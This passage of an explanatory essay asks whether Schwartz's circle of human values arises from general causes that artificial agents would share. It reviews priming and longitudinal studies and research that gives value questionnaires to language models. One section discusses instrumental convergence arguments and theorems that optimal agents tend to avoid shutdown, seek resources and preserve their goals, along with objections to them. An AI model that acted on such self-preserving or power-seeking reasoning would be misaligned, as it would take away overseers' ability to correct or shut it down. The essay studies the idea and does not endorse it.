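Pakizeh and colleagues tried to separate motives from meanings by timing people's answers. If two values are linked in memory, thinking about one should speed up a judgment about the other, whether they support or oppose each other. In the first experiment, 44 students rated the importance of both values in each of 20 pairs, in quick succession. They rated the second value faster when the two were close together or opposite on the circle than when they were in between. In the second experiment, 52 students chose the more important value in each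 pair. They were slowest with similar values and fastest with opposite ones, as expected if people care about similar values to about the same degree.

The third experiment repeated the first with 48 students, who then rated how closely the two values in each pair were related in meaning. Students answered faster when the meanings were related, but allowing for this shrank the effect of the values' positions on the circle by only about 8 per cent. Pakizeh and colleagues conclude that motives link values in memory beyond the meanings of the words.

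That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not fully establish it. A single rating from 0 to 3 is a crude measure of relatedness, so controlling for it removes only some of the influence of meaning. The rating may also miss contrasts, since a student could rate freedom and obedience as unrelated even if each word brings the other to mind. Finally, everyone rated nearly the same small set of pairs, so a few unusual pairs could have affected the whole result.

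The further apart two values lay on the circle, the more a student's importance ratings of them differed, but the correlation was only 0.14 in the first experiment and 0.07 in the third. Relatedness in meaning predicted the difference between the two ratings somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.26. The two maps in Coelho and colleagues' study matched much more closely, at 0.74, but those maps combine the judgments of many people, which removes much of the noise. The results are compatible if meaning accounts for much of the shape of the map and motives strengthen the links between particular values.

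### Approval and consistency

Respondents may also adjust their answers to make a good impression. This explanation assumes that they have an audience in mind and agree on what it approves of. People who care more about approval would rate benevolence higher and power lower than others do, which would make the two values look opposed. But this would produce only one axis, from approved to disapproved values. A second axis would appear only if respondents sought approval from different audiences, such as a strict religious community and a group of artists.

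Pakizeh and colleagues also consider the wish to appear consistent, both to oneself and to the researcher. Someone who has just rated tradition highly may lower their rating of novelty to make their answers fit together, but only if they already believe that tradition and novelty conflict. The wish for consistency can therefore make an existing circle clearer, but it does not explain where the beliefs behind it come from.

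The response times are evidence that deliberate adjustment is not the whole explanation, because people would find it hard to control differences of a fraction of a second across many pairs. The circle also appeared when people judged the similarity of words, and Coelho and colleagues argue that people have less reason to present themselves well in that task than when they rate what matters to them.

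Approval and consistency might also change people's values, not just their answers. Bardi and colleagues note that holding opposite values can lead to inconsistent behaviour, which others may dislike, at least in Western cultures. If so, the circle should be weaker where people tolerate inconsistency. *The Dual Route to Value Change* lists five processes that can change values: priming, adaptation to new circumstances, identification, the maintenance of consistency and direct persuasion. It also proposes that culture influences how each works.

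### What happens when values change

If values are linked within a person, changing one should change others. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 175 students at Cardiff University. The students ranked 16 values and then saw a fictitious ranking, which they believed was the average ranking by other students at the university. Each experimental group saw a different set of four values at the top. The students read an explanation of why people hold those values, then ranked 16 new values. A control group did an unrelated memory task.

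The table shows how many places each group of values rose or fell on average between the two rankings.

| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
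| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

When self-transcendence values rose by 2.34 places, nearly all of the resulting fall was in the opposite group. Some values must fall in a ranking when others rise, but if the fall had been spread equally, the other three groups would each have dropped by about 0.8 places. The students could not have copied this pattern from the fictitious ranking, which gave the opposite values and the unrelated values almost the same average position.

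The experiment shows that the links hold when values change, and the changes are large. It is weaker evidence about why the links hold. The new values were close in meaning to the promoted ones, so the explanation based on meaning also predicts the result. The students may also have wanted to agree with other students and then answered consistently. The change took place within a single session, too short for the students to discover through experience that the values conflict, so any influence of consequences must have come from what they had learned before.

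Four more experiments used priming, which means exposing people to words in one task and observing the effect on a later one. The later tasks measured behaviour or self-assessment, so participants had less chance to make their answers look consistent.

The clearest results came from an experiment in which 107 students memorised words related to achievement, words related to benevolence or, in the control group, names of foods. They then had five minutes to find words in a grid of letters, a measure of achievement. Afterwards, the experimenter asked whether they would volunteer for unpaid research, a measure of benevolence. Compared with the control group, students who had memorised achievement words scored 0.88 standard deviations higher on the word search and volunteered 0.60 standard deviations less. Those who had memorised benevolence words volunteered 0.98 standard deviations more and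 scored 0.37 standard deviations lower on the word search, although this last difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The two tasks didn't compete for time, since everyone had the same five minutes for the word search and the request for help came afterwards. If the effects are real, achievement and benevolence can interfere with each other even when a person could easily pursue both. A learned association between the two values, whether from experience or from language, would explain this, but an immediate shortage of resources would not.

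The other three experiments concerned the axis from openness to change to conservation, and their results were weaker:

- After unscrambling sentences with words about tradition, students were less inclined to deny having negative traits than a control group was, and words about stimulation had the opposite effect. Neither affected how students rated themselves on positive traits. The experiment had 116 participants.
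- Students who had seen words about security were quicker to replace a leaky pen or clean their hands than those who had seen words about self-direction. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. There were 58 participants.
- Students who had seen words about self-direction asked for more answers to quiz questions they didn't know than those who had seen words about security (46 against 24 per cent of those questions). Again, neither group differed significantly from the control group. There were 60 participants.

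These results deserve caution. Many priming results in social psychology have failed to replicate, including some of the best-known effects on behaviour. Effects of nearly one standard deviation are surprisingly large for a short memory task, and Maio and colleagues describe the effects across their experiments as small to moderate. None of the priming experiments included values at right angles to the measured behaviour, so they test whether opposing values conflict but not whether the values form a circle. All the participants were British students.

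Longitudinal studies better test the full arrangement. Bardi and colleagues measured the same people's values twice and subtracted the earlier scores from the later ones, which removes stable differences between people, including those from upbringing. If certain values are linked only because parents pass them on together, we would not expect later changes in those values to form a circle.

For three of the studies, the table shows how much of the variation in the changes two dimensions captured. It also shows the stress of the best unrestricted map and of a map that the researchers forced into Schwartz's four groups.

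| People | Interval | Variation captured | Stress, free and forced | Main departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 pupils in Germany and neighbouring countries | 9 months | 36% | 0.068 and 0.074 | Two pairs of neighbours swapped places |
| 129 British students | About a year | 36% | 0.17 and 0.19 | Achievement fell near the centre |
| 119 British students | 3 months | 33% | 0.15 and 0.23 | Stimulation lay near tradition and conformity |

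The results support Schwartz's arrangement, most clearly in the largest sample, where forcing the values into his groups hardly worsened the fit. Bardi and colleagues report that a fourth study, of adults who were not necessarily going through a major life change, also supported it. If the changes in the ten values had been unrelated except for the effect of centring, two dimensions would have captured about 22 per cent of the variation, or somewhat more by chance. The observed figures are higher, but most of the variation still lies outside the circle's two dimensions. Some of that remaining variation is measurement error, which affects the difference between two scores more than either score alone.

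The worst departure was in the three-month study, where people who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism less (a correlation of −0.26), although the two values are neighbours on the circle. Bardi and colleagues had considered that an organised pattern might take time to emerge, since people may need to experience a conflict repeatedly before they adjust their values. The poorer fit after three months is consistent with that idea, but it would also be expected if people had changed less and measurement error therefore made up more of the difference in their scores.

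These studies come closer than the large surveys to showing that the circle holds within individuals. However, each person contributes only one change, so the studies still compare people with one another. They also do not rule out the explanation that the circle comes from the meanings of the words. If someone understands "success" a little differently the second time, their ratings of related words will also change, and the changes will form the same pattern.

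The evidence counts most strongly against the ideas that self-presentation alone produces the circle and that values are linked only because families or communities pass them on together. It favours the view that the links already exist in people's minds. It does not show whether people first form those links from the consequences of their actions or from language, which are hard to separate in adults who have had decades of experience with both.

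### What each cause requires

The proposed causes differ in what an agent must have before they can operate.

| Requirement | Causes | What they could explain |
|---|---|---|
| A body | Biological needs; anxiety about threats | Why people value pleasure, novelty and physical safety; the contrast between self-protection and growth |
| Other agents | Coordination; group survival; personal or social focus; approval | Why people value benevolence, conformity and power; the contrast between personal and social goals |
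| Only limited resources | Competition for time, money and attention | Why goals conflict at all, but not which goals are neighbours |
| Only a shared language | Similarity in the meanings of value words | Potentially the whole map of people's answers |

Some of these placements depend on how one states the cause. Anxiety is in the row for a body because Schwartz describes a human emotion, but an agent might protect itself against loss without feeling anything. The wish to appear consistent belongs in the row for other agents if it concerns reputation, but the wish to be consistent in one's own eyes requires only a memory of earlier choices and a belief about which values conflict.

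Practical conflict is the most important borderline case. In principle, it can arise in any agent that cannot do everything at once, but Schwartz's own examples nearly always involve other people. The employee's dilemma involves a boss, success is judged by society's standards, and power is held over others. Without other people, goals would still conflict, but most of the reasons for the particular order of values around the circle would disappear.

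Language is the only cause in the table that could reproduce the whole map on its own, but only because its words got their meanings from earlier speakers, who had bodies, lived in groups and had limited time.

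## Which of these causes an artificial agent would share

Every artificial agent shares at least one of these causes, because its resources are limited. A warehouse robot has one battery, and a trading program has a fixed sum to invest. The strongest case for the general explanation would derive the circle from these limits, without relying on human bodies, societies or languages. Limited resources readily lead to trade-offs, but trade-offs form a circle only under further conditions, which many artificial agents would not meet.

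### From trade-offs to a circle

The following geometry is an illustration, not a published result. A rover works alongside other rovers on a distant planet. Each of its actions directs energy to itself or to the others, and either takes the rover onto new ground or keeps it on tested routes. We can draw each action as an arrow on a plane, where one axis shows who gets the energy and the other shows whether the ground is new or tested. A goal is also an arrow, pointing towards the consequences that serve it best. If both arrows have length 1, the action advances the goal by the cosine of the angle between them.

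Suppose the rover puts all its effort into goal A. If goal B lies 60° away, B advances by 0.5. At 90° B doesn't change, at 120° it falls by 0.5, and at 180° it falls by 1. Two goals therefore conflict when the angle between them exceeds 90°.

Limited effort creates trade-offs even between compatible goals. An action halfway between A and B advances each by the cosine of half the angle between them, which is 0.87 for goals 60° apart, 0.71 at 90° and 0.5 at 120°. Full effort on either goal would advance it by 1, so the rover always gives up some progress unless A and B coincide. This is true of any agent with several goals and a limited budget.

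But trade-offs alone do not make a circle. Ten otherwise unrelated goals that compete for the same hours have no order. If each goal were drawn as an arrow, every pair would be about 96° apart, the angle whose cosine is −1/9. Ten arrows can be equally far apart only in nine or more dimensions, so these would not fit on a flat circle.

The shape depends on how many dimensions the consequences have and where the goals point.

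| Main dimensions of the consequences | Directions of the goals | Resulting shape |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any | A line |
| Two | Spread right round | A circle |
| Two | Bunched on one side | An arc without opposites |
| Two | In two opposite bunches | Close to a line |
| Three | Spread in all directions | A sphere, of which a flat map captures about two thirds of the variation |
| Nine | Ten goals, equally far apart | No order |

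Human samples have produced some of the other shapes too, including the arc and the two bunches in Steinmetz and colleagues' clusters.

The goals of an agent with arbitrary goals in a complicated world would probably not form a circle. If there are n independent kinds of consequence and the goals point in random directions, the cosine of the angle between two goals averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 100 kinds of consequence, about 95 per cent of pairs are between 79° and 101° apart, so most goals barely affect each other. The general explanation therefore needs a reason why two kinds of consequence would matter much more than the rest.

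If there is such a reason, geometry limits how many goals can conflict. On a plane, at most three goals can all conflict with one another, because among any four arrows, some pair of neighbours is 90° or less apart. An agent with ten goals in a two-dimensional world must therefore have some that are compatible, or at least neutral.

The agent's priorities are separate, since designers could give a rover equal weights for two opposite goals. Suppose its goals are to charge its own battery (0°), map new ground (90°), charge the other rovers (180°) and stay on tested routes (270°), with weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1. Mapping and staying on tested routes cancel out. Charging itself outweighs charging the others by 2, so the rover's best action points to 0° and advances the four goals by 1, 0, −1 and 0. The rover drains the others' batteries even though charging them has a positive weight, and it would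 do the same with weights of 5, 3, 3 and 3.

Whatever the weights, the best action points in some direction φ and advances a goal at angle θ by cos(θ − φ), which is the cosine model from earlier. If designers gave hundreds of rovers random weights and a researcher recorded how far each rover's actions advanced each goal, the results would form a circle even though the weights would not.

This is the best version of the general explanation that the geometry supports. It makes the circle a property of the agents' surroundings, so we should expect to find the circle in what agents achieve before we find it in their motives. Their motives might come to match this structure if they learn from experience, as Bardi and colleagues suggested for people who repeatedly face the same dilemma. A machine with fixed weights would keep the same motives however often it faced the dilemma.

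The illustration also assumes that a goal stays equally urgent no matter how far the agent has advanced it. If charging becomes less urgent as the battery fills, the rover will charge for a while and then explore, and over a week it may serve both goals well.

### Exploring, and sharing with others

The rover's two dimensions resemble Schwartz's axes only because the example has them built in. Whether other agents would have similar dimensions depends on whether Schwartz's axes have counterparts outside human life.

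Openness to change and conservation plausibly correspond to the choice between exploring new options and exploiting known ones. Suppose a tested route yields a rover 5 rock samples a day. An untested route yields either 2 or 7 every day, with equal probability. A rover with one day left should take the tested route, because the other yields only 4.5 on average. A rover with ten days left should try the new route once and then keep to whichever is better. This strategy yields an average of 4.5 samples on the first day and 6 on each of the other nine, for a total of 58.5, compared with 50 from always taking the tested route.

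Any agent that has to learn about its surroundings faces this choice, whatever its goals. Agents with different amounts of time or knowledge would also choose differently, which provides the variation a circle needs. But the rover's only goal is to collect samples. It explores for as long as that helps it collect more of them, whereas someone who values stimulation seeks novelty for its own sake. Conservation also covers much more than relying on what works, including not upsetting other people and respecting a religion.

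Self-enhancement and self-transcendence correspond to the choice between one's own gain and the gain of others. Here the angle depends on the situation:

- If the rovers share a fixed supply of energy, charging itself and charging the others are directly opposed.
- If each rover has its own solar panel, the two goals are roughly independent.
- If a stuck rover needs another to pull it free, keeping the others charged also serves its own interest.
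- If all the rovers want only a complete map of the planet, giving energy away is not a sacrifice and the axis disappears.

A solitary agent has no axis between its own interests and those of others. The two axes therefore have counterparts in agents that learn and that live among others with partly opposed interests. Many animals meet those conditions, and some machines might too. But such agents could face more than two important trade-offs. Speed against accuracy, or results now against results later, could matter just as much to a machine and would add further dimensions.

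### Personality as a property of goal-directed systems

The psychologist Colin DeYoung has tried to derive personality from the general needs of goal-directed systems. His theory draws on cybernetics, the study of systems that pursue goals and correct themselves using feedback. In *Cybernetic Approaches to Personality and Social Behavior*, DeYoung and Weisberg (2016) apply the term "cybernetic" to artificial systems as well as living ones.

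*Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (DeYoung, 2014) divides goal pursuit into five stages: activating a goal, selecting an action, carrying it out, interpreting the outcome and comparing the result with the goal. It explains the Big Five, the broad traits that account for most of how narrower personality traits vary together, as differences in the mechanisms behind this cycle.

| Trait | Function in the theory |
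|---|---|
| Extraversion | Responding to rewards, meaning signs of progress towards a goal |
| Neuroticism | Defending against threat and uncertainty |
| Openness/intellect | Exploring information |
| Conscientiousness | Protecting long-term goals from distraction |
| Agreeableness | Coordinating one's goals with those of others |

According to DeYoung, all of these except agreeableness reflect mechanisms for pursuing goals in general. Agreeableness exists because humans are social animals, and the basic cycle doesn't strictly need it. This matches the rover example, in which the axis between own gain and others' gain disappeared for a solitary agent.

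The theory also includes two broader traits that resemble conservation and openness to change. Stability is the protection of existing goals and strategies from disruption, and plasticity is the tendency to create new ones. DeYoung treats them as separate traits, with instability as the opposite of stability and rigidity as the opposite of plasticity. The two are nearly uncorrelated when several people rate the same person. He argues that a system in a changing environment needs both, because one that cannot adapt will eventually become unstable.

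If exploring and preserving were related in this way in every agent, they would be about 90° apart on the circle instead of 180°. The evidence on human values is closer to this than the usual drawing of the circle suggests, since Steinmetz and colleagues' estimates for directly opposite values were near zero. The needs of goal-directed systems may therefore explain why exploring and preserving both matter without explaining why they would be opposed.

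Some of DeYoung's claims apply beyond humans. He argues that every cybernetic system must be able to respond to rewards, and that any system with several goals must avoid being distracted before it finishes one. He also notes that nearly all vertebrates share much of the brain architecture for pursuing goals. But he defines traits as responses to kinds of stimulus that have been present in human cultures over evolutionary time, and *Integrating Cybernetic Big Five Theory with the free energy principle* links them to evolved neural mechanisms. An engineer could independently set a machine's sensitivity to reward and its tendency to explore. We can use the theory to identify which parts such a machine needs, but not to predict which settings will occur together.

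One source of conflict in the theory may be weaker in machines. DeYoung notes that people can rarely carry out two actions at once, so they have to pursue their goals in turn. An AI system that runs as a thousand copies can explore with some of them while using proven methods with the rest. The copies still have to share computing power, but like the competition for hours among the ten goals, this doesn't place any goal closer to some goals than to others.

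### Survival and resources as means

Another argument is that an agent could seek survival and resources without fearing death or loving wealth, because both are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". An agent can't pursue its goal once someone switches it off, and more money, energy or computing power helps with most goals. An agent also has reason to preserve its current goal, because it will stop working towards that goal if someone gives it a different one.

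*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into a theorem. It models an environment as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and actions that lead from one state to another. It defines the power of a state as the future reward that the best possible behaviour can obtain from it, averaged over many possible sets of rewards and adjusted for how heavily the agent discounts the future.

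For example, suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state receives 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either receives the larger of the two rewards, which averages 0.67. The second agent has more power in this sense because it has more options.

The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of all the options after the other, once we relabel the states. Then for at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the action that leaves more options is optimal. Shutdown leaves the agent in one state forever, so avoiding it is usually optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) describes a small environment with two rooms and a shutdown state. An agent can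 stay permanently in four of the environment's states, and only one of them is shutdown. For agents that maximise their average reward over time, the proportion there rises from at least half to at least three quarters.

The conditions are demanding, since they require a finite set of states, an agent that behaves optimally, and options that match in a particular way. Turner and colleagues leave agents that learn their behaviour to future work. The count also weights every shuffling of the rewards equally, although training does not pick rewards at random.

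Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to drawing conclusions about real agents from such results. An agent whose highest reward is for shutting down will shut down, even if most other arrangements of its rewards would keep it running. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most sets of rewards favour entering it. A sensible agent might treat all these states as equivalent to shutdown, but then the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

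Thorstad also argues that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help the agent reach its goals. Money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This objection depends on the agent having several goals that limit one another, as the value circle also requires. The agent in the most alarming examples has a single goal, so no other goal limits how it pursues that one.

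Even if the argument for instrumental convergence is right, it predicts only some of the values in the circle. Surviving and protecting its goals would resemble security for an agent, and acquiring resources would resemble one part of power. The agent would value these as means, so they would lose their importance when they stopped serving its other goals. The theorem's sense of power is also broader than Schwartz's, which includes control over people. An agent that sought more options in order to benefit humanity would be seeking power in the theorem's sense.

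The argument that resources help with every goal gives no reason to expect a circle. Taken literally, it implies that every goal lies within 90° of the direction that represents resources, so on a plane all the goals would fit into half of a circle. But in Schwartz's circle, universalism and benevolence lie on the opposite side from power. An agent's goals can lie outside that half if getting resources harms a goal now and helps it later, as when a rover takes energy from other rovers to rescue them tomorrow. The more immediately useful resources are for every goal, the less the goals can oppose each other.

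### The case against a shared circle

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have calculating digits of pi as its only goal. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone will not lead a machine to value benevolence or tradition.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an agent has, while the value circle describes how goals relate to each other. A machine that wanted to calculate digits of pi, count stars and build towers would still face trade-offs among those goals. The thesis therefore gives more reason to doubt that an agent would share the human values in the circle than to doubt that its goals would have any structure. It also concerns which agents are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build.

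An agent with one fixed objective, such as calculating as many digits of a number as possible, is a stronger counterexample, because a single goal has no other goal to conflict or be compatible with. Its subgoals may still compete, as when it must choose between repairing itself and continuing to calculate. But it settles every such conflict by choosing the option that produces more digits, so it has no independent priorities to arrange in a circle.

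Many AI systems may not have only one aim. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. This is one informal conversation about an imaginary case, so it is weak evidence of how the model would act. But it suggests that a model trained on human writing brings other aims to a task even when its instructions mention only one.

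A survey of copies with identical priorities could not reveal a circle, as with the copies of Ann earlier. Their motives may also lack the axis between own gain and others' gain, since each copy advances its own goals by helping another.

Machines also lack three things that shape human values: bodies that feel pleasure and can be hurt, childhoods with years of instruction by parents, and relatives to care about more than strangers. Without these, an agent could differ from humans in how its values relate to each other as well as in which values it holds. For humans, seeking novelty conflicts with safety partly because an injured body is hard to repair. A program with a backup can take risks in a simulation and lose only time, so stimulation and security may hardly conflict for it.

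### The ten values in a machine

A machine may face only some of the requirements from which Schwartz derived the ten values, so any counterparts to the other values would have to come from something else. The table gives a judgement for each value, based on the arguments above.

| Value | Possible counterpart in a machine | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Choosing its own methods and keeping its options open | Room to plan; useful for most goals |
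| Stimulation | Seeking results that it cannot yet predict | A need to learn, or a reward for novelty |
| Hedonism | No clear counterpart, since a reward signal need not involve pleasure | The capacity to feel |
| Achievement | Completing tasks to a high standard | A measure of success and, for Schwartz's version, people who judge it |
| Power | Control over money, computing power and perhaps people | Goals that need resources, or people who stand in the way |
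| Security | Staying in operation and protecting its data and goals | A goal that takes time to reach |
| Conformity | Following its operators' rules | Training or penalties |
| Tradition | Keeping to established procedures | Inherited practices, and a reason to respect them beyond their usefulness |
| Benevolence | Helping its regular users or partner machines | Lasting relationships with particular others |
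| Universalism | Concern for everyone whom its actions affect | Designers who aim for it, or training material that conveys it |

An agent could acquire self-direction, stimulation, achievement, power and security merely by pursuing goals and learning. These values are next to each other on the circle, except for a gap at hedonism. The other four are social values, which depend on other agents or on deliberate training. The general causes would therefore place a machine's goals along an arc instead of around the whole circle.

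Companies train their assistants to follow rules and help users, which gives these systems something like conformity and benevolence. These two values are neighbours in Schwartz's original order, but they might not be in an assistant. Users may ask for help that the operator's rules forbid, and if this happens often, conformity and benevolence will regularly conflict. The assistant could then have values that resemble human ones, but in an order that no human sample has shown.

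### Learning values as concepts

A machine might also acquire human values without facing the situations that produced them. One hypothesis, based on neuroscience and machine learning, is that people learn most of their values as concepts in language. On this view, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns to predict what a person will see and hear, and comes to represent concepts similarly when they occur in similar contexts. For example, a child hears "honest" alongside "good" long before honesty brings any reward.

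An older part of the brain learns from basic rewards such as food and attaches positive or negative feelings to these concepts. The feelings spread to nearby concepts. If people in a culture often mention success and influence together, someone who learns to enjoy success will tend to see influence more favourably. The front of the brain then uses the concepts to make plans, and plans that work become habits of thought. The concepts matter most when basic needs are satisfied. A hungry person plans how to find food, while a comfortable person has fewer strong rewards to follow and relies more on the culture's ideas about what one should do.

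If this is right, it explains neighbouring values better than opposite ones. Feelings that spread to nearby concepts would make people value achievement and power together. The effect would fade with distance, leaving distant values unrelated. Opposition would need another cause, such as language that regularly contrasts freedom with obedience, or experience of having to choose between them.

Language models could share much of this process. They learn by predicting text, so they may come to arrange value concepts in a similar way. Developers then often reward answers people prefer, which resembles the way feelings become attached to concepts in the brain. But a language model has no hunger or fear, and it learns from the writing of many cultures instead of growing up in one. In people, bodily needs often override learned values, as when someone gives in to temptation, so a model without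 such needs might fit the circle more neatly than people do.

The hypothesis is speculative, and neuroscientists disagree about how the brain forms values. It is also uncertain whether rewarding a model's answers makes it choose actions based on the value concepts it has learned, or only teaches it which answers people approve of.

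## What language models show when asked about their values

Most of the direct evidence about artificial agents comes from giving language models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. The answers produce a map close to the human circle with some of the instructions researchers add and almost no structure with others, so the meaning of the results depends on those instructions.

### One questionnaire, five kinds of prompt

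Rozen and colleagues gave the 57-item questionnaire to six models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, and two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models answered all the questions in a single session, and the researchers ran 300 sessions for each kind of prompt. They did this at two temperature settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of each word. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

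The plain prompt contained only the usual instructions. The other four asked the model to answer as someone in particular:

- a person with a given title and surname, with surnames from five ethnic groups
- a person of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a character whom the model had described earlier in two or three sentences
- a person who holds one of the values, described in a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws"

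The table shows the mismatch between each model's map and the human map at a temperature of 0.

| Model | Plain | Surname | Age, job and hobby | Character | Named value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
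| Gemma 2 27B | None | 0.23 | None | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Assuming that the two maps being compared have the same overall size, the mismatch would average roughly 0.92 if the 19 values were in random positions, and would be roughly 0.03 between the two human maps from 2012 whose coordinates correlated at 0.99 and 0.98. GPT-4's map under the plain prompt was therefore no closer to the human circle than expected by chance. Naming a value in the prompt brought every model's map much closer to the human map than to a random one.

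The plain prompt also gave unstable results. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.42 at a temperature of 0 but 0.82 at 0.7. For the larger Gemma at a temperature of 0, some values did not vary between sessions, so there were no correlations to map.

Two Gemma models could produce most of the circle from prompts that gave ordinary details about a person but didn't name a value. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.12 with only a title and surname, almost the same as its 0.11 with a named value (lower is better). The larger Gemma did slightly better with an age, job and hobby (0.15) than with a named value (0.17).

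The models reproduced the human ranking of values more easily than the circle. For many combinations of model and prompt, the order of the 19 values correlated with the human order at more than 0.8, although GPT-4's order under the plain prompt hardly resembled it. Some values still ranked differently than they do for people. When the prompt named a value and the temperature was 0, four of the six models ranked tolerance first on average, while people rank it sixth. All six ranked the protection of nature between fourth and tenth, while people rank it twelfth. All six also ranked control over others last or second to last.

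### How one named value produces a circle

Naming a value worked so well because it made a model's scores fall with distance from that value around the circle, reaching their lowest point on the opposite side. Rozen and colleagues found much the same pattern in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

For example, a model that answers as someone who obeys all rules will tend to rate security highly and independent action low. The prompt mentions neither, so the model must get those connections from somewhere else. The result was similar when the two Llama models answered the questions one at a time, so it does not depend on the model seeing the whole questionnaire at once.

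The wave follows the earlier cosine formula and peaks at the named value. A circular map also needs peaks spread around the circle, which the researchers produced by naming every value in turn. If they had named only power and universalism, the same model would have produced something close to a line. In human surveys nobody chooses the peaks, so the circle reflects real differences between people. The circle in these models doesn't show how they differ when no value is named.

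In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with seven models released between 2022 and 2025 and more than five million questions across several tests. Their prompts both named and defined a value. For power, for example, they asked the model to imagine being a person who values social status and control over people and resources. They measured the ten original values with a 40-item questionnaire and scored the match with the human map out of 100.

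Scores ranged from 71 to 88, whereas ten values placed at random would average about 17. Newer models did not score consistently higher. Mixtral (2023) had the highest average at 87, while Flan-T5-XXL (2022) and GPT-OSS-120B (2025) both averaged 77. If general ability produced the circle, we would expect more improvement over those years. The results fit better with the circle coming from knowledge that models already had in 2022.

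Yehudai and colleagues also varied the mix of answers. When each of the ten value prompts supplied a tenth of the answers, the models averaged 79. The average rose to 83 when 53 per cent of the answers were given without a value prompt, to represent people with no dominant value. They took the 53 per cent from Witte and colleagues, but that is the share for Hungary, and the share across all 30 countries was about 30 per cent. The error probably matters little, because the map changed only slightly between mixes.

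### Knowing the circle and being organised by it

These prompts may test what a model knows about people instead of what motivates the model. A novelist who doesn't care about money can still fill in a questionnaire as a miser would. If the novelist did the same for 19 characters, each devoted to a different value, the answers could closely reproduce the circle, which would be evidence of how well the novelist understands people. Yehudai and colleagues accept this limit and make no claim about psychological states inside the models.

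*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge without asking models to play a role. The researchers gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked which value each text expressed. For instance, a text about the need for people to learn on their own expresses self-direction. Two other models had chosen the labels. At least one of two human readers agreed with the label for 95 per cent of the texts, but both agreed for only 61 per cent, so many of the texts were ambiguous.

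The 20 models in the main analysis chose the expected value 68 per cent of the time. If their answers did not reflect which values are close together, their mistakes should be scattered around the circle. To estimate that scatter, Chetvergov and colleagues shuffled each model's wrong answers, keeping fixed the number of errors for each value and the model's overall tendency to use each label. Neighbouring values accounted for 51 per cent of the actual errors, compared with 24 per cent after shuffling. Opposite values accounted for 6 per cent, compared with 11 per cent after shuffling.

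The models therefore encode roughly which values are neighbours, even when nobody asks them to imagine a person. This could explain the wave, because a model could rate each item by how close its meaning is to the named value. Coelho and colleagues' participants similarly produced a circle by judging the meanings of value words.

The models also confused some values more often in one direction than the other. They labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. A circle cannot represent this difference, because the distance between two values on it is the same in both directions. The models seem to treat concern for everyone as a form of kindness to particular people, but rarely the reverse. Individual models differed greatly, and one labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence.

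A better test of whether the circle organises a model's priorities is to change one value and watch the rest. If power rises, achievement should tend to rise too, while universalism and benevolence should fall. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that a targeted prompt raised the power score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, from 0.44 to 0.85, while the other nine values stayed close to where they had been. The researchers present this as a success because they wanted to adjust one value without disturbing the others, but it also means that the shifts the circle predicts did not appear, at least with this model and prompt.

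The same study varied the circumstances in the prompt, such as economic hardship and pressure from social norms, without asking for any particular value. As the pressure increased, achievement, hedonism and stimulation became markedly more likely to fall. These three are neighbours on the circle, so we would expect them to move together. But benevolence and universalism, which lie opposite achievement, hardly changed. The models showed some compatibility between neighbours and little sign of conflict between opposites, much like the human correlations in Steinmetz and colleagues' more successful clusters.

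### When a model hardly varies

Researchers asked 106 language models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, politics and work. They asked each question in 625 imagined situations. They marked every question as counting for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values, then used each model's answers to give it a score for each value. For comparison, they used the answers of about 95,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey.

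The models clustered together near the edge of the human data or beyond it. Most of them were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other. About 92 per cent of this gap came from a difference in average priorities. The comparison exaggerates how unusual the models are, because country averages differ much less than individuals do. A model can differ from every country's average and still resemble some individuals.

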